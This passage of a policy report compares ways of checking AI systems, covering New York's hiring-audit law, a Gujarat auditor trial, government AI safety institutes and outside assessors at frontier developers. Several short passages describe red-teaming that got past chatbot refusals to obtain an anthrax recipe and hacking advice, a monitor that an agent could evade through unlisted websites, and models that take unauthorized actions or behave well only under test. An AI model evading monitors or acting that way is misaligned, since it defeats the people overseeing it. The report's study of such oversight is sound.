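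Employers have a reason to hide bad results. Local Law 144 requires no action after a bad audit, so an employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the software. But a published result, like any bias test, can become evidence in a discrimination case. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that a possible fine for not publishing is the smaller risk. The law's incentives may therefore lead employers to publish mainly good results, although the published reports alone cannot prove it.

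### The Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on the department's first two years of enforcement. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. They also repeated the department's earlier review of 32 companies with published bias audits.

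The complaint system barely worked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. Fixing the phone line would not help applicants who never receive a notice.

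The department had found one problem in its review of the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Nobody has ruled on whether these were actual violations.

The department lacked technical specialists, but that explains only part of the gap. It had a formal workbook for such reviews but, according to DLA Piper, had not followed it. It also had an arrangement to consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department did not consistently ask that office for help, even to decide whether a tool fell under the law.

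The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this claim is weak because it had hardly looked for violations. It said limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and technical help with reviews. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

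### Loose definitions and weak checking

For the companies in the Comptroller's sample, the constraint was verification capacity. They had all published an audit, so whether the law's definition covered them was hardly the main difficulty. Much of the evidence was already public, and the Comptroller found more problems without inventing a new test. Much of the capacity already existed in an unused workbook and a neighbouring office.

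Employers that publish nothing are harder to check. An investigator first has to find out whether they use covered software, and then how much weight recruiters give to its output. The investigator can often determine that weight from records. If an employer rejected every applicant who scored below 60, for example, the score was decisive regardless of the company's written policy. But if recruiters actually give the score and their own rating equal weight, the employer is lawfully exempt, and further inspection would not make it subject to the law.

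Sources disagree about whether the department could have investigated without first receiving a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempted it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. Local Law 144 grants no special investigative powers, but it doesn't require a complaint either, so the department could probably have done much more than it did.

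More inspectors would catch poor audits and employers that wrongly exempt themselves, but they would not help applicants whose employer is correctly exempt. To help those applicants, the city would have to change the law's definition of covered software, for instance to include any software that scores or filters applicants. It could also make every large employer declare which hiring software it uses, including software it considers exempt. A false declaration would be easier to prove than a false account of how much a recruiter relied on a score.

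New York is now expanding the department's capacity while the hiring law stays the same. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that automated decisions are among his priorities. If the department finds more violations, that would support the claim that verification capacity is the limit. Levine is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, so hiring audits may get only a small share of the new staff's time.

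Connecticut and Illinois have chosen different rules. Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about such software but not to audit it. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider bias tests when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to run tests they might otherwise fear. Illinois has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions since January 2026. Neither law depends on an audit industry, but proving a violation in Illinois still requires measuring the effect.

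### Whether the audit market is mature

People rely on audits of company accounts partly because the profession has settled most of the questions that Local Law 144 leaves open. A recognised body approves the auditors, who work to agreed criteria, have some independence from their clients, and can be liable for a careless opinion. There are also enough auditors to meet demand. AI auditing has made uneven progress on these points.

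Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate impact ratios but sets few other criteria for an audit. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, but the department has set no requirements for that data. It has also set no threshold for statistical significance. An employer can limit the data to one region or period if the summary explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same software.

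When the audit firm Eticas wrote software to automate the calculations, it found similar problems with the law's data requirements, its metrics and the range of people it includes (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). Eticas sells broader audits, so it would gain from a more demanding law, but the department's guide confirms many of the gaps. A 2025 study cited in *Applied and Filtered* examined 116 public audits and described them as incomplete evaluations of bias.

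Criteria for company procedures are more developed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk reviews through which a company controls its use of AI. A certifier checks whether the company has these procedures and follows them. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio, so a company could hold a valid certificate and still sell hiring software with a ratio of 0.6. The EU's first harmonised standard for the AI Act also sets no minimum ratio.

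A national accreditation body can check certifiers of management systems, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence these certifiers need. New York has nothing equivalent for bias audits. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the law sets no qualifications. The September 2026 White House accord, in which AI companies promised to bring in outside assessors, doesn't define who qualifies either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave assessors' qualifications undefined.

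New York's rules disqualify an auditor that has helped to build, sell or use the software, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor that reports bad ratios may therefore lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

Wright and colleagues found 19 audit reports within a month of the law's start, five of them from software vendors, and the later study found 116. The searches differed, but together they suggest that firms will enter the market once a law creates demand. In 2024 the British government counted 524 companies that supplied AI assurance, a broader category that includes consulting and testing software. They employed about 12,600 people and added roughly £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of the companies specialised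 in AI assurance, so these totals are a poor guide to how many people can test a model competently.

Britain's 2025 roadmap for the AI assurance industry described the quality of assurance, skills and access to information as obstacles to growth. The government planned a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million innovation fund. These are early steps for a profession, which come before deciding who qualifies to practise. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while traditional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that people with one skill don't automatically have the other.

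Desai reports that the American accountants' association and AIUC, an AI certification company, now offer a joint product that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. The tests are repeated every quarter, which suits software that changes more than once a year.

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers and employment agencies, so an auditor whose report is wrong faces no obvious penalty under the law. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit supplied by their software vendor complies. An employer that pays a fine because of a bad audit might recover the money under its contract with the auditor. A rejected applicant has no such contract, and a careless audit could give her misleading evidence about the software that rejected her.

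### The trial in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether a different way of paying auditors makes them more honest. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit by a private firm. On paper, the system had several protections that New York lacks. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

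The plants nevertheless chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent.

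The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The table compares both systems with New York's hiring audits.

| | Hiring audits in New York | Old system in Gujarat | Reformed system in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer or vendor | Plant | Researchers, at random |
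| Who pays | Employer or vendor | Plant | Central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | Fixed, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | No routine system | Very little oversight | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Consequence of a false report for the auditor | None specified in the law | Possible loss of certificate | The same, plus lower pay in the second year |

Engineering colleges carried out the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

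Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Six months after the last audits, independent measurements by the researchers showed that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

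Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more accurately when the central pool paid them. This is important evidence that the old problem was not a lack of skill, because the firms could measure pollution properly when they had a reason to.

The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. The accuracy bonus was probably too small to work alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest measurement cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per audit, while the difference between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500. A purely self-interested auditor would still have gained by inventing readings, unless it also feared losing its certificate or its place in the scheme. The parts also depend on each other, since rechecks do less good if plants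 can still reward lenient auditors with repeat business, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

### What AI audits could copy

Rechecks would be the easiest part to copy for hiring software. A second auditor could recalculate the ratios from the applicant data behind a published report. At Gujarat's 20 percent rate, the 116 public audits would require about 23 rechecks. This would not require a new method, but the city would need a right to see the data, and auditors would have to keep it.

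A central pool is also feasible. Employers could pay a fee to the city, which would assign each one an auditor and pay the auditor a fixed rate. Many firms can do the required arithmetic, so it matters little which one the city assigns. More complex audits would be harder to assign at random, because an auditor might need months to learn how a system works, and vendors would worry about showing their software to firms that also work for competitors.

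The reform improved auditors' incentives, but it did not solve the problem of companies that never hire an auditor. About 70 percent of plants in the reformed group submitted an audit each year, compared with 74 percent one year and 64 percent the next in the other group, and neither difference was statistically significant. Plants that did not submit usually claimed that the rule did not apply to them, much as employers do in New York.

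Honest reports also need consequences. Gujarat's regulator could compare the readings with legal limits and close a plant or cut off its electricity. Between 2008 and 2011 it took 4,269 actions against plants in the sample, from warning letters to orders to disconnect power. If New York's auditors became perfectly honest, more employers might publish ratios below 0.8, but Local Law 144 would still not require them to change anything. Any pressure to change would have to come from discrimination law, customers or jobseekers.

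Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries. The main difference for AI is measurement. Auditors and rechecking teams in Gujarat used the same standard instruments, so a large gap between their readings suggested a false report. Two honest evaluators who test a frontier model for dangerous abilities may disagree because they asked different questions or gave the model different tools. Paying evaluators centrally would remove one reason to misreport results, but a recheck could not reliably distinguish a dishonest evaluator from one who used a different test.

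## Government AI safety institutes

Several governments now test frontier models themselves through AI safety institutes, instead of relying on auditors whom the developers choose and pay. These public bodies look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded the first in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him the pace of development surprised even them. The United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since created similar bodies. Governments built these institutes to supply verification capacity, so their record is a direct test of how much that capacity achieves on its own.

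### Britain and the United States

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI.

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | America's CAISSI |
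|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams (March 2026) | "Tiny", with recent departures (November 2026) |
| Budget | £360 million over an unstated period (May 2026), and another £120 million (October 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) |
| Head | Interim director (May 2026) | Acting director, who also runs NIST (November 2026) |
| Models tested | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others (May 2026) | Include leading Chinese models (2026) |
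| Time for tests before release | No legal minimum | No legal minimum |
| Power over developers | None | None, works by voluntary agreement |

The British headcount comes from the AI Security Institute's home page. The New York Times reported in May that the whole organisation had roughly 100 people, but that figure is probably for technical staff only.

The budgets are harder to compare because the British sums cover unstated periods. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of Britain's annual one, which implies Britain spends around $80 million, or £60 million, a year. At that rate, £360 million would last six years. The extra £120 million announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) would fund the American centre for about 16 years.

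British staff below senior leadership earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". If CAISSI paid the British maximum, its whole budget would cover the salaries of about 51 people and leave nothing for computers. A government may find a hundred specialists willing to accept such a pay cut for a few years, but it would struggle to staff a large permanent inspectorate that way.

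No comparable 2026 figures for the two institutes' computing resources seem to be public. Figures for national supercomputers are a poor substitute. Japan's ABCI 3.0, for example, has 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that chip counts do not show who may use a machine.

CAISSI has had trouble with leadership as well as money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the Commerce Secretary had asked two White House officials in the spring to help manage the centre, and that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to an Associated Press report carried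 by ABC News, some critics fear that the executive branch might politicise safety decisions, and that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. In June a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to close or neglect, but would not by itself give it power over developers.

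In July the new government of Andy Burnham disbanded the department that the British institute belonged to. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Computer Weekly, expects the reorganisation to take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

Smaller institutes mostly work on methods. Singapore has published a testing toolkit that names specific attacks on AI systems, and its government has committed to testing frontier models itself. Canada has renamed its body the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute and promised to expand it. Its national research council has also advertised jobs evaluating frontier models. Australia opened its centre only this year.

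### Access by invitation

The British institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. In a session that The New York Times watched in May, four of its experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute also measures what models can do, for instance by giving them a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It reports its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and tells the institute what it has done.

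Developers decide what the testers see. Researchers at the British institute receive no information about how the leading models were trained, so they must infer a model's abilities from its behaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It may have had access before the announcement, and so more than six days for testing.

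If a developer refuses access or grants it late, it breaks no British law on testing, and the institute cannot demand the model, delay its release or fine the company. The institute can examine whatever the company later releases and warn ministers about it. Ministers can also apply pressure, as when Burnham questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November about what they were seeing in their research. A regulator may be able to step in if another law covers the product, as Ofcom did with Grok on X, but the Online Safety Act gives nobody a general right to inspect a frontier model before its release.

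Refusals are also hard to count. A list of models that an institute has tested does not show which others it requested, and a company that never submits a model has nothing to announce. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Commons in May that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. This suggests that no major developer had shut it out completely, but "engaged" could mean anything from months of early access to a few meetings.

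Mythos shows that companies can distribute access unevenly when nothing obliges them to grant it. Although the risk was global, no institute outside Britain and the United States received the model, including those of Canada, Japan and Singapore. Some may not have asked for it, or may have lacked the staff and secure computers to handle it. They could still benefit indirectly from British work. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Britain has cooperation agreements with the American centre, Singapore's institute and other partners, and coordinates an international network on measuring advanced AI.

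The break-in at Hugging Face led some British politicians to question the voluntary system. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter of 4 September, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. The government's most prominent statement since then still relies on cooperation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked AI companies on 30 November to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. For now this is a proposal to other governments, though it could eventually become a right of access.

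### What testing has changed

The best evidence that government testing improves models comes from the testers. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". His team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March that the institute had found many vulnerabilities in models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

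These accounts are plausible, because a developer has good reason to fix a flaw that could embarrass it, but they don't measure how much the repairs helped. If the same team attacked the repaired ChatGPT and needed 60 hours instead of six, the public would have some idea of the improvement. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so earlier repairs have not yet produced a model without them. Each new model may also have new weaknesses, which would hide the benefit of repairs to the old one.

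The public learns only part of what the institutes find. Britain's institute publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies, partly because a detailed account of a successful attack would help criminals. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained in September that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date then proposed fell during a recess.

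In the United States, CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. CAISSI still publishes other material. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what its user could already do. Other testers can use such guidance, but a customer or a state attorney general needs the test results to know whether a particular model is dangerous.

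An institute can also change policy through its advice. In late November the British institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published, created a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year. Few research groups have that kind of influence, but none of these steps obliges a developer to change a model.

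### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The main evidence against the view that governments mostly lack capacity comes from the mapping by Schwab and colleagues. It covers the European Union and nineteen countries, from Britain, Japan and South Korea to Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland. None of these jurisdictions has a company that trains frontier models, so each has to govern products that foreign companies build.

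Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed risks specific to such systems. The researchers searched the 101 qualifying documents for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They normally made one record for each relevant section of a document, noting who bore the duty and whether it was binding. A section counted as an evaluation provision only if it identified a body and specified what that body should measure or check. A duty to hold a yearly audit did not qualify if the section didn't specify what to audit. Outside experts checked the results for each country.

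The overall finding that 22 percent of provisions are in binding law needs careful interpretation, because the other 78 percent include voluntary guidance and bills that have not passed. A government that issues another long guideline lowers the percentage without weakening any law. The figures for evaluation are more informative.

| Provisions on evaluation and verification | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 136 |
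| Provide for self-assessment | 90 |
| Provide for an independent third party | 30 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law and require somebody to carry out an evaluation | 4 |
| In binding law and apply to the company that built the model | 2 |

Only about 4 percent of the evaluation provisions are binding, far below the overall share. The two binding provisions that apply to model developers are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's 2025 AI law. The Korean provision contradicts the working paper's opening summary, in which Schwab and colleagues write that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The Korean duty falls on a broad class of AI businesses, which may explain the discrepancy. The paper is also inconsistent about Taiwan, which has evaluation provisions in a results table but none in the text.

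Another 23 provisions create laboratories, toolkits or reporting cycles without requiring anyone to be tested. Schwab and colleagues examined safety and evaluation institutes in ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. None of these national institutes has enforcement powers. The EU's AI Office is the only body in the sample that can act on its evaluation results. Britain's institute, which lacks the AI Office's powers, has almost three times as many technical staff as the Office's evaluation unit had in July.

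Schwab and colleagues conclude that the gap outside the EU is one "in authority rather than in capability". Their data support the claim about authority much better than the claim about capability, because they recorded the powers each body has on paper but, as they acknowledge, not its staff, budget or technical skill. Legal texts cannot establish that an institute has enough capability. Prabhakar and colleagues, who designed a framework for scoring national AI policies, argue for the same reason that legal force should be assessed separately from resources and implementation.

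Legal texts can also understate how much pressure a government applies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study leaves out defence and national security, although Britain's institute works closely with the security services and may have influence through them that no published document records. It also leaves out companies' voluntary commitments, which are the basis of most testing. Because the researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, they were likely to find European law the most complete.

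Even so, the mapping identifies a real rule constraint, as the anthrax test shows. The institute had the staff, access and method to establish that the chatbot would give out the recipe. If the developer had refused to fix the flaw, the institute could not have forced it to, even with a bigger budget. The conclusion is less clear for dangers the institute cannot yet test for reliably, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because a power to ban unsafe models would achieve little until someone could tell which models were unsafe.

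### Whether testers should have powers

Defenders of institutes without powers usually argue that companies tell them more. Narayan said in March that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing". Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with AI development in the United States and China, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

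A developer that shows an unfinished model to an institute that cannot punish it gets expert testing at little risk. If the institute could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to approve every message to it. A law can compel a company to hand over documents, but it is much harder to compel an engineer to mention a vague worry about a result she does not understand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside testing of a possible flaw is worth £1 million to a developer. The developer will share the flaw with an institute that cannot punish it. If the institute can punish, and sharing carries a 20 percent chance of a £10 million penalty, the developer expects a net loss of £1 million from sharing and keeps quiet. If a legislature also sets a £10 million penalty for concealment, sharing becomes the better choice once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10 percent. The power to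 punish can therefore increase or reduce disclosure, depending on how likely concealment is to be detected.

The evidence from real cases is mixed. Anthropic gave Mythos to the British institute and not to the EU's AI Office, which fits the theory that companies prefer testers without legal powers. However, the AI Office could not yet enforce its rules in April, and the British institute had more specialists and an established relationship with the company. California's investigation of OpenAI suggests that legal powers can obtain more information. Under subpoena, the company reported far more losses of control in testing than it had disclosed publicly. The British institute has worked with developers for three years without learning how they train their models, which suggests that voluntary cooperation gives testers only limited information.

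Depending on the companies' goodwill also gives a tester a reason to soften its findings on one model so that it is invited to test the next, much like an auditor in New York who wants to keep a client. The British government has other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new government biosecurity laboratory, which the Treasury announced in the same package as the institute's extra money. There is no sign that this has influenced the tests, and the institute has reported that every leading model it tested had major gaps.

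CAISSI's experience suggests that an institute without powers can still face political interference, even though there is less to gain from controlling it. CAISSI cannot block a model, but its findings could embarrass a company or the president, and the White House has brought it under closer control.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. This works because engineers broadly agree on what a crash test measures and what a car should withstand. Most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found specify a kind of test but not what counts as passing. An AI regulator with the same powers would have to set the pass mark itself, and companies could challenge every refusal as arbitrary.

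American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot suspend their licences. A separate regulator can, so pilots have a safe place to report mistakes while the industry remains subject to binding rules. Britain has an institute that tests frontier AI, but no body that enforces rules for it. The aviation example supports keeping the institute's researchers apart from the people who impose penalties, but it doesn't support going without penalties.

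Separating testing from regulation would also help when the tester causes an incident. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. If the institute were also the regulator, it would have to judge its own precautions.

Parliament could give the institute a right to see models before release and leave penalties to another body. Japan's AI law of 2025 goes less far, relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies. A similar law in Britain might let the institute publicly name companies that withheld models. A developer that granted access and then ignored the institute's findings would still face no sanction unless Parliament also created a duty to act on them.

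## Outside assessors inside frontier developers

Since September 2026, the largest American developers have promised to bring in private assessors, and two of them have already let outsiders examine their internal systems. These assessors can see far more than a government tester who receives only a finished model, but they too depend on the companies' permission.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Later statements name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

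*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the wording of the accord's four commitments. The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
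|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Roadmap by 31 December, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Hired by 31 December |
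| Independent board committee | To receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Trump defended self-policing partly on the ground that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". This argument about verification is odd because the third commitment requires every company to find an outsider who can do that.

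The accord may still have some indirect legal force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor checks its models when none does, a state could sue it for deception, as Florida has done over OpenAI's safety claims. It would be harder to sue a company that had hired a weak auditor, because the accord doesn't define a good one.

The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether controls work as intended, and a control can pass that check and still be inadequate. Suppose a company's monitor raises an alarm whenever an AI agent tries to open one of fifty listed websites. An auditor might confirm that the alarm sounds every time, even though an agent could do the same damage through an unlisted website. To catch this, the auditor would have to judge whether the monitor was designed to cover enough.

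### Hiring the auditor before setting the standards

Under the December dates, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards to audit against. On 31 December it needs only a roadmap for its controls.

This order has reasonable explanations. Contracts take time to negotiate, and an auditor who arrives early can learn how the company works. An assessor can also find problems worth fixing without a standard that defines a pass. METR's *Updates* describes how one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

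The danger is that the auditor will help write the standards and then judge the company against them. Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, argues that a favourable report deserves scrutiny if the assessor helped design the controls. A company could avoid this conflict by using separate firms for advice and auditing, but the accord doesn't require it to. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to state which risks they left out.

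Strict entry requirements would probably favour established firms like Schellman, which sells such assessments, over younger research groups like METR. But these two proposals would place very little burden on an honest assessor of either kind.

A bigger problem is that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish any of their work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January. The minimum standards are due the same day, so the committee may have little to review beyond the fact that they exist. A company could meet every deadline before any outsider had reached a conclusion about its models.

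### What Anthropic and OpenAI already allow

Two signatories had assessors before the December meeting. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

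OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
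| Access | Similar to an employee's | Less than METR's | Embedded, within limits agreed with each |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Agreed with each |
| Payment | Any fee unclear; METR is a nonprofit with outside funding | Any fee unclear; both companies are investing in evaluation | Unclear |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can redact them | More limited than METR's | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
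| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | Anthropic can withdraw access | OpenAI can withdraw access |

The access in the first column goes well beyond what METR had before. For a review of Anthropic's risks in 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Both methods leave the company largely in control of what the assessor looks at. An assessor who works in the office can follow a model through training and ask an engineer about a decision on the day she makes it.

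Neither company has to continue its arrangement. Both have announced their assessors publicly, so expelling one after a critical report would be embarrassing. A company could draw less attention by negotiating a narrower scope next time, or by giving the most sensitive questions to an assessor with weaker publication rights.

### What the public can read

An assessor's right to publish matters less if the company can remove the evidence. METR's recent work for Anthropic lets us compare the old terms with the new ones.

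*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's account of its own risks. The reviewers worked under an agreement that predated the October announcement and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

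On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access for this study. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

The public therefore saw less of the important evidence when METR had better access. This is partly unavoidable, because an assessor who sees more secrets has more that the company will not want to publish. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible for a report on how to do AI research faster, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development has some reason to welcome those redactions. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything commercially valuable. In October Anthropic described the redactions it could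 require as narrow, whereas METR describes a right to redact any information that is not already public, which includes most of what an employee sees at work.

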